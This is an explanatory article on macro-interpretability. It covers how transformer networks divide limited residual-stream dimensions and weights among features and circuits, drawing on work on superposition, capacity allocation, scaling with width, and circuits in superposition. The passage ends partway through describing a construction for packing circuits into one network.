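# Macro-interpretability: how a neural network divides limited capacity among its circuits

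## What macro-interpretability proposes

Macro-interpretability is a proposal within mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network by working out what its internal parts compute. Researchers usually study one computation at a time, such as how a language model continues a repeated phrase or finds the right name to end a sentence. They call the parts of the network that carry out such a computation a circuit. But a trained model contains many circuits, which must all fit into the same fixed set of weights. In a forum comment of May 2023, the interpretability researcher Joseph Bloom gave the name macro-interpretability to the questions of what determines how much of the network each circuit gets and how circuits affect one another when they share it.

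### Components, features and circuits

Most of today's language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a row of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives out, at every position, a probability for each possible next token. In between it keeps one vector, a long list of numbers, for each position. The vector starts as a stored code for the token there, the embedding, and then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has attention heads, which bring in information from earlier positions, and an MLP layer, a bank of neurons that works on one position at a time. Every one of these components reads the vector through one matrix, computes something, and adds its result back through another. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, called the running total the residual stream. At any depth it is simply a sum:

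stream = embedding + everything that the components so far have written

One last matrix, the unembedding, turns the finished vector into a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary.

Because components only add to the stream, a component in layer 30 can still read what another wrote in layer 3. Elhage and colleagues described such links as virtual weights. Multiplying the matrix through which the earlier component writes by the matrix through which the later one reads gives the earlier component's direct effect on the later one. Before a component reads the stream, layer normalisation shifts and rescales the vector so that its length is always about the same. Elhage and colleagues treated this as a detail they could fold into the neighbouring weights. It matters more for questions about capacity, because a component then reads each signal only in proportion to everything else in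 the stream, and one large new signal makes all the old ones smaller.

The terms "feature" and "circuit" come from work on vision. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, an image classifier. They define a feature as a direction in a layer's activations that represents some property of the input, and a circuit as a set of features and the weights that connect them. For example, InceptionV1's curve detectors get their input mainly from line detectors and cruder curve detectors, and feed into detectors for circles and three-dimensional shapes. Language model researchers more often treat whole components as the nodes of a circuit. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) defines a circuit as a sparse subgraph, usually of attention heads and MLP layers, that is responsible for a given behaviour, and mentions single neurons and learned features as alternative nodes.

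Olah and colleagues also found neurons that made no sense as single features. One responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They explained this by superposition, in which the network spreads a feature over many neurons, presumably to fit in more features than it has neurons. This is possible because a space of *d* dimensions has only *d* directions at right angles to one another, but has room for far more that are nearly at right angles. Features stored this way interfere, since a strong signal along one direction looks like a faint signal along its near neighbours, but the interference does little harm as long as overlapping features rarely appear in the same input. Superposition is a bigger problem for the researcher than for the network, because a single weight between two neurons with five meanings each stands for 25 possible connections.

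### Tools for looking inside

To find out what a component does, researchers ablate it, which means they remove it or replace its activity with something uninformative, and see what changes. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) uses ablation to investigate what the rest of the model does when a prediction rests on a few dozen components. The other components might prepare information for later tokens. If so, deleting everything at one position except that position's circuit should preserve the prediction made there but worsen the predictions of later tokens. The ablation showed no such effect.

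The logit lens converts the residual stream at an intermediate layer into a prediction of the next token. In *interpreting GPT* (2020), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist applied GPT-2's unembedding at each of the model's 48 layers, turning a vector of 1,600 numbers into scores for 50,257 tokens. Very early layers sometimes gave nonsense. Later layers gave shallow guesses, often of the right part of speech, and then better ones. Given "We train GPT-3, an aut", the model's early guess was "oreceptor", before it settled on the correct "oregressive". *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens fails to give plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT Neo, partly because different layers may represent the same feature differently. The tuned lens corrects for this with a learned translation at each layer, and its predictions improve smoothly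 with depth.

Researchers use sparse dictionaries to try to undo superposition. A sparse autoencoder learns a long list of directions and rewrites each activation vector as a sum of only a few of them. Researchers hope that each direction is one feature. A transcoder learns a similar list but predicts an MLP layer's output from its input, so that researchers can follow how some features give rise to others. Even a very long list can miss features. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah describes a dictionary of 13 million features that covered some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, although the model, Claude, also knew about small coffee shops there. Olah guessed that the full number of features is at least a hundred times larger.

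### Why the residual stream is in demand

The stream has a fixed width, from hundreds of dimensions in small models to tens of thousands in large ones, and components have no other way to pass information up the model. Elhage and colleagues compared its dimensions to memory or bandwidth and roughly estimated how many neurons share them. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. At layer 25 of a 50-layer transformer, the layers below therefore have about 100 neurons for each dimension of the stream, and the layers above have about as many reading from it. In the GPT-2 model that nostalgebraist used, each layer has 6,400 neurons, so the lower half has 153,600 writing into 1,600 dimensions. The neurons cannot each have their own dimension, so Elhage and colleagues concluded that the layers must be communicating in superposition.

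Two facts ease the pressure on the residual stream's limited capacity. A single attention head works with only 64 or 128 dimensions in many models, so two heads can easily write to separate subspaces without interacting. In large models, the embeddings and unembeddings also mostly occupy a small fraction of the stream, which leaves the rest free. But whatever a component writes stays in the stream until another component cancels it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of such canceling in certain neurons whose output weights point almost exactly opposite to their input weights, so that each neuron reads a signal and writes its negative.

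The count probably overstates the demand, since only some neurons are active on a given token and many of them may write similar information. It shows that components must share the stream, but not how much they compete for space. Elhage and colleagues expected demand to be high, but the networks they analyzed had at most two layers and no MLPs.

Limited capacity may not be the only reason for circuits to share a subspace. *Rewirable Circuits in Transformers with Loom Attention* (2026) proves that an ordinary transformer, at a given token, can switch whole heads on and off but not the separate links between them. Suppose a task needs writer 1 to reach reader 1 and writer 3 to reach reader 3, and all four use the same subspace. With all four on, writer 1 also reaches reader 3 and writer 3 reaches reader 1, so the two circuits interfere. Separate subspaces would prevent this, but then no later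 task could connect a writer in one group with a reader in the other, however wide the model's residual stream.

### Bloom's "circuit economics"

Bloom's comment appeared under a post by Stefan Heimersheim and Alex Turner, who had found that the length of the residual-stream vector grows roughly exponentially from layer to layer in many transformers. They guessed that this growth lets new information outweigh old. Turner wondered whether it would also make it hard for signals to pass between distant layers. If so, a huge number of possible connections could be ruled out, and interpretation would be much easier.

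This interested Bloom because it would be a regularity of the whole model rather than a fact about one circuit, and it would affect which circuits were likely to exist. Bloom called the usual study of single circuits "micro-interpretability", after microeconomics, and the study of these wider patterns "macro-interpretability". Bloom thought documenting circuits was fine, but it also seemed important to explain how they relate to each other, and in particular how a model comes to divide its limited stream and weights among the circuits it could learn.

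Bloom gave three reasons for the comment's other label, "circuit economics". First, resources are scarce, because even circuits that reduce the loss (the measure of prediction error that training lowers) on quite different inputs use the same weights and disturb each other's signals in the same activations. Second, there are value chains, because the network builds features out of other features. Third, circuits compete. Once one circuit predicts something well using one rule of thumb, the training updates that would build a second circuit to predict the same thing using a different rule may get smaller.

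The analogy is a little loose, since scarcity, supply chains and rival producers are standard topics in *micro*economics. "Macro" here refers to scale, because macro-interpretability studies how capacity is distributed across all of a model's circuits at once.

### What the proposal predicts

Bloom meant the comment as a framing and scattered the predictions through it. Restated so that a measurement could go against them, the main ones are these:

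- Circuits share weights and stream. Damage to the parts that one circuit uses should then spill over into others. A model in which each circuit kept to its own components and its own subspace would count against the claim.
- The return on capacity differs by layer. Bloom expected later circuits to do more to reduce the loss because their inputs are more refined, and read the growth of the stream as a sign of this. If equal amounts of early and late machinery turned out to be worth the same, the prediction would fail.
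- Circuits worth keeping early in training may fall below the cut-off later. Bloom compared this to inflation. There should be circuits that form, help for a while, and then shrink even as the model as a whole gets better.
- Some signals directly change the predicted token, and others are useful only to later circuits.
- Several circuits may supply the same signal. Later circuits should then keep working, at least in part, when a researcher ablates one of the suppliers.

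Bloom also predicted how the distribution of circuits across layers should change during training. Early in training, valuable circuits should be spread across many layers. Later, the model should keep mainly early-layer circuits that many others depend on and late-layer circuits that make the best use of their outputs. This is the most specific prediction in the comment and probably the hardest to check, because much of an early-layer circuit's effect on the loss comes through the circuits that use it.

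### Output signals and intermediate signals

Bloom called output signals "consumer goods" and intermediate signals "capital goods", an economist's term for goods used to make other goods. Bloom linked intermediate signals to what Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, had called modular circuits, which begin and end inside the network, so that other circuits can use what they produce.

There are clear examples of intermediate signals. GPT-2 small has a known circuit for sentences that mention two people, name one of them a second time, and call for the other name next. If the two are John and Jane and John comes up twice, certain heads write a mark in the stream to that effect. The mark by itself does not point to Jane. It is useful to a later head that does. A second case comes from a small network that Nanda studied, which adds numbers *x* and *y* modulo a fixed number. The network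 computes waves, sines and cosines of the inputs at certain frequencies *w*, and at the end combines them for each candidate answer *z*. With *s* standing for *x* + *y*, the combination is:

cos(*ws*) · cos(*wz*) + sin(*ws*) · sin(*wz*) = cos(*w*(*s* − *z*))

The right-hand side is largest when *z* is the correct sum. Until that last step, the waves say nothing useful about the answer.

Bloom first took the success of the logit lens as a sign that intermediate signals increase over the layers. Turner asked why, since a signal that is useful only in combination with others need not be readable through the lens. Bloom replied that this was a mistake and that output signals are the ones that seem to increase with depth. Bloom also withdrew, as far too extreme, a suggestion that output signals might be the only sort, which would mean that everything inside a transformer could be read as a draft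 of its prediction. Bloom still suspected that intermediate signals are less common than people think.

The corrected inference is reasonable, since output signals are presumably building up if the lens gives better predictions at later layers. But the hunch about intermediate signals does not follow, because the lens translates everything into vocabulary and misses whatever does not translate. It can also mislabel signals. nostalgebraist gave GPT-2 a text in which the phrase "when people say plasma" appears twice. The model predicted the second "plasma" correctly, but the lens showed the word only in the very last layers. At the first "plasma", the word stayed unusually visible deep into the network, where one would expect guesses about the *next* word. nostalgebraist tentatively suggested that early layers preserve rare words so that later positions can copy them. If so, the lens was showing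 an intermediate signal as a prediction.

Bloom's reply to Turner contains a better test, which has two parts. The first is to compare a vector that carries some signal with the unembedding. If the vector aligns strongly with particular tokens, it is an output signal. The second is to add the vector to the residual stream at an early layer and, separately, just before the unembedding. If the effects are very different, circuits in between must be using the signal too. A signal can pass both parts, and Bloom thought many features might.

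### What "allocation" can mean

An obvious objection to using economics here is that it explains prices and quantities by what people want, and nothing in a network wants, bargains, saves or chooses. Describing a model as "allocating" its capacity could easily imply a planner that does not exist.

"Allocation" here means only the division of capacity that results when training minimises the loss under constraints. The number of weights and the width of the residual stream are fixed, and there is often a penalty on large weights, known as weight decay. Researchers often describe this process as if the model had intentions. For example, nostalgebraist wrote that a model "will try to" spread a computation over many layers, but the accompanying explanation doesn't depend on the model having any intentions. Weight decay penalises the square of each weight, so a change of size 1 in a single layer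 adds a penalty of 1, while four changes of size ¼ in four layers add 4 × 1/16, or ¼ in total. Training therefore tends to spread the change across layers.

Competition is likewise a metaphor for an effect of training. With the usual loss for language models, training pushes up the correct token's logit in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model already assigns to that token. At *p* = 0.1 the push is 0.9. If one circuit has raised *p* to 0.9, the push left for any other circuit that would help with the same token is 0.1, so the second circuit forms slowly or not at all.

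On this reading, the economics implies that at a true minimum, each circuit's last bit of capacity should be worth about the same, because moving a little capacity from one circuit to another could not lower the loss. But real training stops short of a minimum and depends on the order in which the model learns things, so a circuit may keep its capacity because it formed first. Inferring that something was worth having because a model has it also requires knowing every constraint on the model's training. In an earlier comment under the same post, Bloom reasoned that weight decay penalises the large weights behind the growing stream, so the growth must be valuable enough to outweigh the penalty. But many training recipes exempt the scaling parameters of layer normalisation from weight decay, so a model can enlarge its signals there without penalty.

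Counting the circuits is a worse problem, I think it is fair to say, than the missing planner.

Measuring how much capacity each circuit gets requires an agreed list of circuits, and *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) points out that the features from sparse autoencoders are not a unique decomposition of a model's activity. Two researchers using different dictionaries of features could identify different circuits in the same model, and so disagree about how much capacity each one uses. This is a bigger problem for some of Bloom's predictions than for others. Deciding whether two circuits supply "the same" signal requires some way to tell signals apart, whereas the rise in loss when a given layer is removed can be measured without a dictionary.

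### The name and the idea

Bloom called the proposal "very speculative" and did not claim that it was original or useful in practice. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023), published the same month, described almost the same project without the name. Olah imagined a graph of the dependencies between circuits, with each circuit's use of capacity and marginal effect on the loss, and hoped that it could explain both how models learn and why larger models predict better. The guiding example was the induction head, an attention head that continues a pattern it has seen earlier in the text. Induction heads are a microscopic mechanism, but their appearance during training makes a visible bump in the whole model's loss curve.

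The two disagree about what should come first. Bloom thought existing software already made it quick to take many interesting measurements across a model. Olah wanted a solid account of features and circuits before anything larger, and thought superposition was an obstacle to getting one. Olah worried that people who start from a plausible large-scale story tend to find support for it whether or not it is true. A vision model's layer just before its dog-head detector already contains detectors for snouts, fur and eyes, so a researcher looking for a "dog detector" there will seem to find one, and a researcher looking for markets inside a transformer runs the same risk.

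Hardly anyone has taken up the name, and no organised field of macro-interpretability grew out of Bloom's comment. Bloom's own later comments on the forum deal with sparse autoencoders for GPT-2 small, and Bloom and Heimersheim both co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a broad review of the field. Researchers continued to study the same questions under other headings, such as superposition, training dynamics and scaling laws, and most of the evidence on Bloom's predictions comes from work that was not designed to test them.

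## How limited dimensions are divided among features

For whole circuits, the idea that the last bit of capacity should be worth about the same wherever it goes is only an expectation. For features there is a definition and a derivation. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, worked out both the year before Bloom's comment. (Polysemanticity is the tendency of single neurons to respond to several unrelated features.)

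### A feature's share of a dimension

Take a layer with *D* dimensions that represents some larger number of features. Each feature *i* has an embedding vector *W*ᵢ, which the network adds to the layer's activity in proportion to how strongly the feature is present. The dot product *W*ᵢ·*W*ⱼ is zero when two vectors are at right angles and large when they point the same way. Scherlis and colleagues define the capacity of feature *i* as

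*C*ᵢ = (*W*ᵢ·*W*ᵢ)² / Σⱼ (*W*ᵢ·*W*ⱼ)²

where the sum runs over all the features, including *i* itself. The top of the fraction measures how strongly the layer represents the feature. The bottom adds the interference from every other feature that overlaps with it. Since the bottom contains the top plus a number of squares, *C*ᵢ can never be less than 0 or more than 1. It is exactly 1 when the feature is at right angles to all the others. A feature with no vector at all gets 0 by convention.

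Suppose the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and a later component reads feature *i* by taking the dot product of the layer's activity with *W*ᵢ. Then *C*ᵢ is the fraction of the variance in that reading that comes from feature *i*. At a capacity of 0.5, half of that variance is interference from other features.

The simplest case of sharing is two features in one dimension, with vectors 1 and −1. For either of them the top of the fraction is 1 and the bottom is 1 + 1, so each gets 1/2. Five features of equal length can share two dimensions as the corners of a regular pentagon. Each vector is then 72° from two of the others and 144° from the other two, so the bottom of the fraction is

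1 + 2 cos²(72°) + 2 cos²(144°) = 1 + 0.19 + 1.31 = 2.5

and each feature gets 1/2.5, or 0.4. In both cases the shares add up to the number of dimensions: 2 × 1/2 = 1 and 5 × 0.4 = 2.

They can never add up to more. Scherlis and colleagues prove this, and Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, give a shorter proof. Add up the matrices *W*ᵢ*W*ᵢᵀ over all the features to get a *D* × *D* matrix *F*, which records how heavily the features together use each direction. The bottom of the fraction for *C*ᵢ is then *W*ᵢᵀ*FW*ᵢ. Assume that the vectors between them span all *D* dimensions, so that *F* has an inverse. (If they don't, the same argument works in the smaller space that they do span, and the total is lower.) The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

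(*W*ᵢ·*W*ᵢ)² ≤ (*W*ᵢᵀ*FW*ᵢ)(*W*ᵢᵀ*F*⁻¹*W*ᵢ)

Dividing both sides by *W*ᵢᵀ*FW*ᵢ shows that *C*ᵢ is at most *W*ᵢᵀ*F*⁻¹*W*ᵢ. Over all the features, these upper limits add up to the trace of *F*⁻¹*F*, which is *D* because *F*⁻¹*F* is the *D* × *D* identity matrix.

But the total can be lower than *D*. Two features of equal length at 60° to each other in a plane get 0.8 each, or 1.6 in total, even though the plane has room for both at right angles.

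### Why some features share and others do not

To find the best division, Scherlis and colleagues treat the loss as a function of the capacities. They assume that extra capacity for a feature never raises the loss, and that for every division that adds up to *D*, some set of vectors produces it. They prove the second assumption for their own definition of capacity. The best division therefore uses all *D* dimensions.

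A feature's marginal return is the fall in loss per unit of extra capacity it receives. Suppose two features each have part of a dimension, with marginal returns of 3 and 2. Moving 0.01 of a dimension from the second to the first lowers the loss by about 0.01 × (3 − 2) = 0.01, so the original division was not the best one. At the minimum loss, all features with partial shares must therefore have the same marginal return, which Scherlis and colleagues write as λ. The marginal return may be higher than λ for a feature that already has a full dimension, because it can take no more, and lower for a feature with no capacity, because it has none to give up.

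The allocation depends on how quickly the returns fall. As an invented example, suppose three features worth 4, 2 and 1 share two dimensions, and a feature of value *v* and capacity *C* contributes *v*(1 − *C*)² to the loss. Its marginal return is 2*v*(1 − *C*), which falls as *C* grows. Setting this return to λ for all three features makes their missing shares, 1 − *C*, proportional to 1/4, 1/2 and 1. The missing shares must add up to 3 − 2 = 1, so they are 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7.

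Now suppose that the contribution to the loss is *v*(1 − *C*). The marginal returns are 4, 2 and 1 no matter how much capacity each feature already has. Moving capacity from a less valuable feature to a more valuable one therefore lowers the loss until the more valuable feature has a full dimension.

| Value of feature | Share if loss is *v*(1 − *C*)² | Share if loss is *v*(1 − *C*) |
|---|---|---|
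| 4 | 0.857 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.714 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.429 | 0 |

With the squared loss, the total loss is 0.57 if the features share dimensions and 1 if the top two get a dimension each. With the other loss, sharing gives 1.71 and the all-or-nothing division still gives 1. So the features' values alone don't determine whether they share. Sharing is better when returns diminish, because the last part of a valuable feature's dimension then reduces the loss less than it would as the first part of a lesser feature's share. If returns are constant or increasing, the feature that benefits most from the first part of a dimension also benefits most from the rest, so it gets the whole dimension.

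The example also bears on Bloom's comparison with inflation. If a fourth feature, also worth 4, is added to the squared case, λ rises from 1.14 to 2. The two features worth 4 get 0.75 each, the feature worth 2 gets 0.5, and the feature worth 1 loses its whole share, although its own value has not changed. The connection to inflation is an inference, since Bloom was describing circuits during training and the calculation only compares two finished optima.

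### Sparsity and curvature

Whether returns diminish in a real network depends on its task and its data. Scherlis and colleagues worked this out for a small network that has to compute a weighted sum of squares, *v*₁*x*₁² + *v*₂*x*₂² and so on, with fewer neurons than there are features. Each neuron adds up its inputs and squares the total. When two features share a neuron, the squaring also produces their product, *x*₁*x*₂, which has no place in the right answer. The average loss comes to

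(*k* − 1) Σᵢ (*n*ᵢ − *v*ᵢ)² + 2 Σ (*W*ᵢ·*W*ⱼ)²

where *n*ᵢ is the squared length of feature *i*'s vector and the last sum runs over all pairs of different features. The first part is the error from giving features the wrong weight, and the second part is interference.

Sparsity affects the loss through the kurtosis, *k*. When each feature is scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, *k* is the average of *x*⁴, which is high for a feature that is usually zero and occasionally large. If the feature is non-zero with probability *p*, then *k* is proportional to 1/*p*. As features become sparser, the first part of the loss increasingly outweighs the second, so it is worth accepting more interference to represent another feature.

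The curvature follows from this. Once each vector has its best length, the marginal return on capacity for feature *i* works out as

2 [(*k* − 1)*v*ᵢ / ((*k* − 3)*C*ᵢ + 2)]²

When *k* is above 3, the denominator grows with *C*ᵢ, so returns diminish and features share dimensions. When *k* is exactly 3, as for a normal distribution, *C*ᵢ drops out and returns are constant. When *k* is below 3, returns increase, and the best network gives a full dimension to each of the *D* most important features and ignores the rest. For features with a uniform distribution when they are active, *k* is 1.8/*p*, which equals 3 at *p* = 0.6.

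Features can all have partial shares at once if their importances are within a factor of (*k* − 1)/2 of each other. For these uniform features, that factor is 8.5 if each is active on 10% of inputs and about 90 if each is active on 1%. Most features that a language model could use, such as a mention of a particular person, are probably much rarer. If the result carries over to language models, they should have few features with a dimension to themselves and a great many with small shares.

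### What toy models found

The theory partly explained results that were already known. A few weeks earlier, *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) had described tiny networks trained to compress artificial features into a few dimensions and then recover them. Each network mapped an input *x* to ReLU(*W*ᵀ*Wx* + *b*), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training penalised the squared difference between output and input, weighting the more important features more heavily.

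Without the ReLU, the best such network keeps the *D* most important features and drops the others regardless of how sparse the features are, but with the ReLU, the result depends on sparsity. One experiment had five features of varying importance and two dimensions. When the features were always active, the two most important ones got a dimension each. When each was zero on 80% of inputs, the network represented four as two pairs of opposite directions and ignored the fifth. At 90%, the directions of all five formed a pentagon.

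The ReLU removes some interference. When only one of two opposite features is active, the reading for the other is negative, and the ReLU sets it to zero, which is correct. Errors appear only when both are active at once, which happens less often when features are sparse.

Elhage and colleagues had already measured each feature's fraction of a dimension, using a formula algebraically the same as *C*ᵢ. In networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the fractions clustered at a few values corresponding to regular shapes: 3/4 for a tetrahedron, 2/3 for a triangle, 1/2 for an opposite pair, 2/5 for a pentagon and 3/8 for a twisted cube called a square antiprism. The average fraction stayed close to 1/2 over a wide range of sparsity.

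The equal-return rule does not predict those particular fractions. Scherlis and colleagues explain them by the geometry of arrangements that waste no capacity. In all such arrangements, the features fall into blocks. Features in different blocks are at right angles, and the shares within each block add up to a whole number. The compression networks of Elhage and colleagues tend to have many small blocks, so only certain fractions are possible. The same rule applies to the sum-of-squares network, but that network puts all its partly represented features into one large block, where the shares vary smoothly with importance.

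Elhage and colleagues also varied how often one feature in a pentagon arrangement was active. When it was active more often, the other features moved away and left it more space. When it was active about 2.5 times less often than the others, the best arrangement switched abruptly to two opposite pairs, and the rare feature was not represented. But training often got stuck in the worse of the two arrangements. The theory doesn't account for this, because it describes only the best division. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear what would generalise to real networks.

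Ivanov and colleagues later repeated these experiments on a larger scale, training 3,200 such networks with 1,024 features and between 16 and 512 dimensions. They found that the capacities added up to approximately the number of dimensions throughout, with slightly more waste when features were very sparse. So the assumption that networks use all their capacity holds up well, though they tested it only in toy models.

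In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) used 10,000 equally important and equally frequent features, with an average of 50 active at a time. In narrow networks, the features still split into two groups, one with vectors of ordinary length and one with vectors of almost zero length. As the width grew, more features joined the first group, until beyond a critical width it included every feature. The paper's theory puts this width at roughly *E* · log(*n*/*E*), where *n* is the number of features and *E* is the average number active at once. For this experiment that is about 265, times a constant that depends on how much the strength of an active feature varies.

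Identical features do not get identical shares of capacity, as they would if returns simply diminished. A likely reason is that the first small amount of capacity given to a feature barely helps. Representing a feature brings interference, which in a narrow network raises the loss more than leaving the feature out. Returns on capacity may therefore increase at first and diminish only later. When Guo and colleagues made some features more frequent than others, the frequent ones were represented first and took up more dimensions, as expected if capacity goes where it lowers the loss most. They mention one similar finding from language models, in which narrow models trained to imitate a larger one stopped improving below a critical width of the same form, but they did not test their own predictions in language models.

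### Width and loss in language models

If dimensions are scarce, making a model wider should lower its loss in a predictable way. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) tested this first in toy networks and then in real ones. The researchers controlled the amount of superposition through weight decay. Strong decay kept most feature vectors near zero, while reversed decay pushed every vector towards length 1.

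When there was little superposition, the loss came mostly from features the network left out and was close to their total frequency. How fast the loss fell with width *D* therefore depended on the data. If the *r*-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/*r*^α, with α above 1, the loss falls roughly as 1/*D*^(α − 1).

Under strong superposition, the network represented every feature, and the loss came from overlaps between their vectors. The loss fell as 1/*D* for a wide range of frequency distributions. When there are far more vectors than dimensions, their squared overlaps are about 1/*D* even in the best arrangements, so doubling the width halves the interference. The pattern breaks down when frequencies fall off very steeply. Liu and colleagues observed that the exponent is about 1 or 2(α − 1), whichever is larger, but did not derive this. Under strong superposition too,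 frequent features did better than rare ones, with longer vectors and smaller overlaps.

They then examined four families of open language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with roughly 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and took its vector from the unembedding. The mean squared overlap between these vectors did fall roughly as 1/*D*. The part of the loss that depends on model size fell as a power of 1/*D*, with an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04. For DeepMind's Chinchilla models, they inferred an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06 from published figures.

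Both numbers are slightly below 1. This agreement is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Tokens are only the features that a model has to tell apart at the very end, and the toy networks lack attention and MLP layers, which could introduce other errors. Wider models are also usually deeper, so some of the improvement that Liu and colleagues attribute to width could come from depth. A follow-up, *Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026), fits separate terms for width and depth, and reports that the losses of the Pythia models agree well with one term that falls as 1/width and another that falls as 1/depth. This separates the effects of width and depth, but does not show whether overlapping vectors cause the width term.

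Knowing how a model's total loss depends on its width is not enough to determine how the model divides that width among features, as the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) also notes. Two models with the same width and the same loss could use their dimensions for different features.

### Neurons that match across models

Some evidence about how capacity is divided among features comes from individual neurons. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) studied "Rosetta neurons", which respond in nearly the same way in separately trained models. To find them, they ran about 10 million tokens of text through two language models of similar size and computed the correlation between every neuron in one and every neuron in the other. They kept a pair only if each neuron was the other's best match. They reasoned that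 a neuron that represents a single feature should have a counterpart in another model trained on similar data, whereas a neuron that mixes many features will mix them differently in each model.

Across language models with up to 30 billion parameters, the number of matching neurons grew as a power of the total number of neurons, with exponents between about 0.5 and 0.7 (*R*² around 0.99). Vision models with up to 5 billion parameters gave exponents in the same range. At an exponent of 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many matching ones, so matching neurons make up a smaller fraction of the total in larger models.

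Dravid and colleagues ran two controls to check whether the trend could have come from the search procedure, since larger models offer more candidates for a match. They first ran the same procedure on untrained networks and found few matches and no systematic growth. They then shuffled the input positions for one of two trained models, so that the correlations compared responses to different pieces of text. This left only 20 to 100 matches, again with no consistent trend.

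To explain the power law, they built an allocation model much like that of Scherlis and colleagues. The thing in short supply here is clean neurons rather than dimensions of the residual stream. Each feature *r* has an importance *w*ᵣ and an isolation score *s*ᵣ, which compares how much of the variation in its most dedicated neuron comes from that feature and how much from everything else. The network maximises

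Σ *w*ᵣ log(1 + *s*ᵣ)

while the scores can add up to no more than a constant times *N*, the number of neurons. The logarithm makes returns diminish. At the optimum, every feature with a positive score has the same value of *w*ᵣ/(1 + *s*ᵣ), which is the equal-return rule again, except that no feature ever reaches a ceiling like *C* = 1. If importance falls off with rank as 1/*r*^β, with β above 1, the number of features clean enough to match across models grows as *N*^(1/β).

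The observed exponents would correspond to values of β between about 1.4 and 2. Dravid and colleagues assumed, based on earlier theories, that importance follows a power law, so the count growing more slowly than *N* is by itself only a weak test of the allocation model. Liu and colleagues found that token frequencies fall off with an exponent close to 1. If importance were the same as frequency, and features behaved like tokens, the number of matching neurons should grow almost in proportion to *N*. For the allocation model to be right, importance must fall off faster than token frequency does.

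The model also predicts a widening gap between the two groups of neurons, which is a better test of it. As networks grow, the most important features should get cleaner neurons, while the remaining neurons carry a more crowded mixture. In Pythia, Dravid and colleagues compared each neuron's output weights with the unembedding vectors. In larger networks, the matching neurons pointed more sharply at a few tokens, and the others stayed unselective. For the vision model OpenCLIP, they asked GPT-5.4 whether the images that most activated a neuron had a single visual feature in common. As the network grew, the proportion of neurons that passed rose among the matching neurons and fell among the rest. These are rough measures of how clean a neuron is, but they are quite different from each other and both moved in the predicted direction.

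Matching neurons in larger Pythia models also responded more to code and mathematics, relative to how common these were in the text. All the Pythia models trained on the same mixture of data, so the larger ones had not seen more code. This fits the idea that extra room goes to features further down the ranking. Still, neither Dravid and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues measured how much a language model's loss would fall if one feature got a little more room. Their results support consequences of the allocation theory, while the evidence for the equal-return rule itself comes from toy models.

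### Features are not circuits

Capacity in this sense is a feature's share of one layer's dimensions. Bloom's question was about circuits, which also take up weights. The theory of Scherlis and colleagues covers some computation as well as storage, but their sum-of-squares network only computes the same simple function of every feature, in one step, and adds up the results. The formula for *C*ᵢ does not include how many circuits use a feature or how many weights they need to use it. Even if a layer stored "the text is in French" and "the last word was a verb" at right angles, with a full dimension each, the model would need further weights to work out whether both are true. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* likewise treats computing new features as requiring additional resources, and the limits on how many computations can share the same weights need separate arguments.

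Circuits also depend on one another in a way that the features in these toy models do not. In the sum-of-squares network, the marginal return on a feature's capacity depends only on that feature. Suppose instead that two intermediate signals are useful only in combination, so that their part of the loss is *v*(1 − *C*₁*C*₂). The marginal return on the first is then *v* times the capacity of the second, and vice versa. If neither has any capacity, both returns are zero, and no small change in either one alone lowers the loss, however large *v* is. The equal-return rule holds at that point as well as at the best division, so it cannot be used to distinguish good allocations from bad ones when circuits depend on each other.

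## How many circuits the same weights can hold

A feature that is absent from an input adds nothing to a layer's activity, so it doesn't interfere with anything. But a circuit's weights stay in the network even when its task doesn't come up, and any noise that reaches them can pass to the next layer. A network can therefore hold far more features than circuits, even if only a few circuits are active at a time.

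### Packing small networks into a large one

In *Circuits in Superposition*, Bushnaq and Mendel (2024) modelled each circuit as a small neural network with its own task and asked how many would fit into one large network. If the large network has 1,000 neurons per layer and each small one needs 10, then 100 fit without sharing neurons. Bushnaq and Mendel let the small networks share neurons, provided that any one input needs only a few of these networks.

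They gave each small network its own random set of directions in the large residual stream, and copied each of its neurons onto several of the large network's neurons. Averaging the copies recovers the small neuron's value even if other circuits have disturbed one or two of them. They calculated that the circuits' combined parameter count, times the number of circuits active at once, can be as large as the large network's parameter count, up to logarithmic factors.

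The calculation worked for one layer, but over several layers the noise would have grown too fast. Linsefors and Bushnaq (2025), in *Circuits in Superposition 2*, fixed this with a different construction and reached nearly the same count. Their large network is a plain stack of layers with *D* ReLU neurons each and no residual stream. It holds *T* circuits with *d* neurons per layer, of which at most *z* are active on any input. They build the weights in four steps:

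1. Divide the *D* neurons of each layer into *d* blocks. The first neuron of every circuit goes into the first block, the second into the second block, and so on, so that two neurons of the same circuit never land on the same large neuron.
2. Copy each circuit neuron onto *S* large neurons inside its block. Choose them so that no two circuits have more than one of these large neurons in common.
3. For each circuit, write weights that average its copies in one layer, apply the circuit's own weights, and send the results to its copies in the next layer. The large network's weights are the sum of these over all circuits.
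4. Shuffle the positions from layer to layer, so that circuits that collide in one layer rarely collide in the next.

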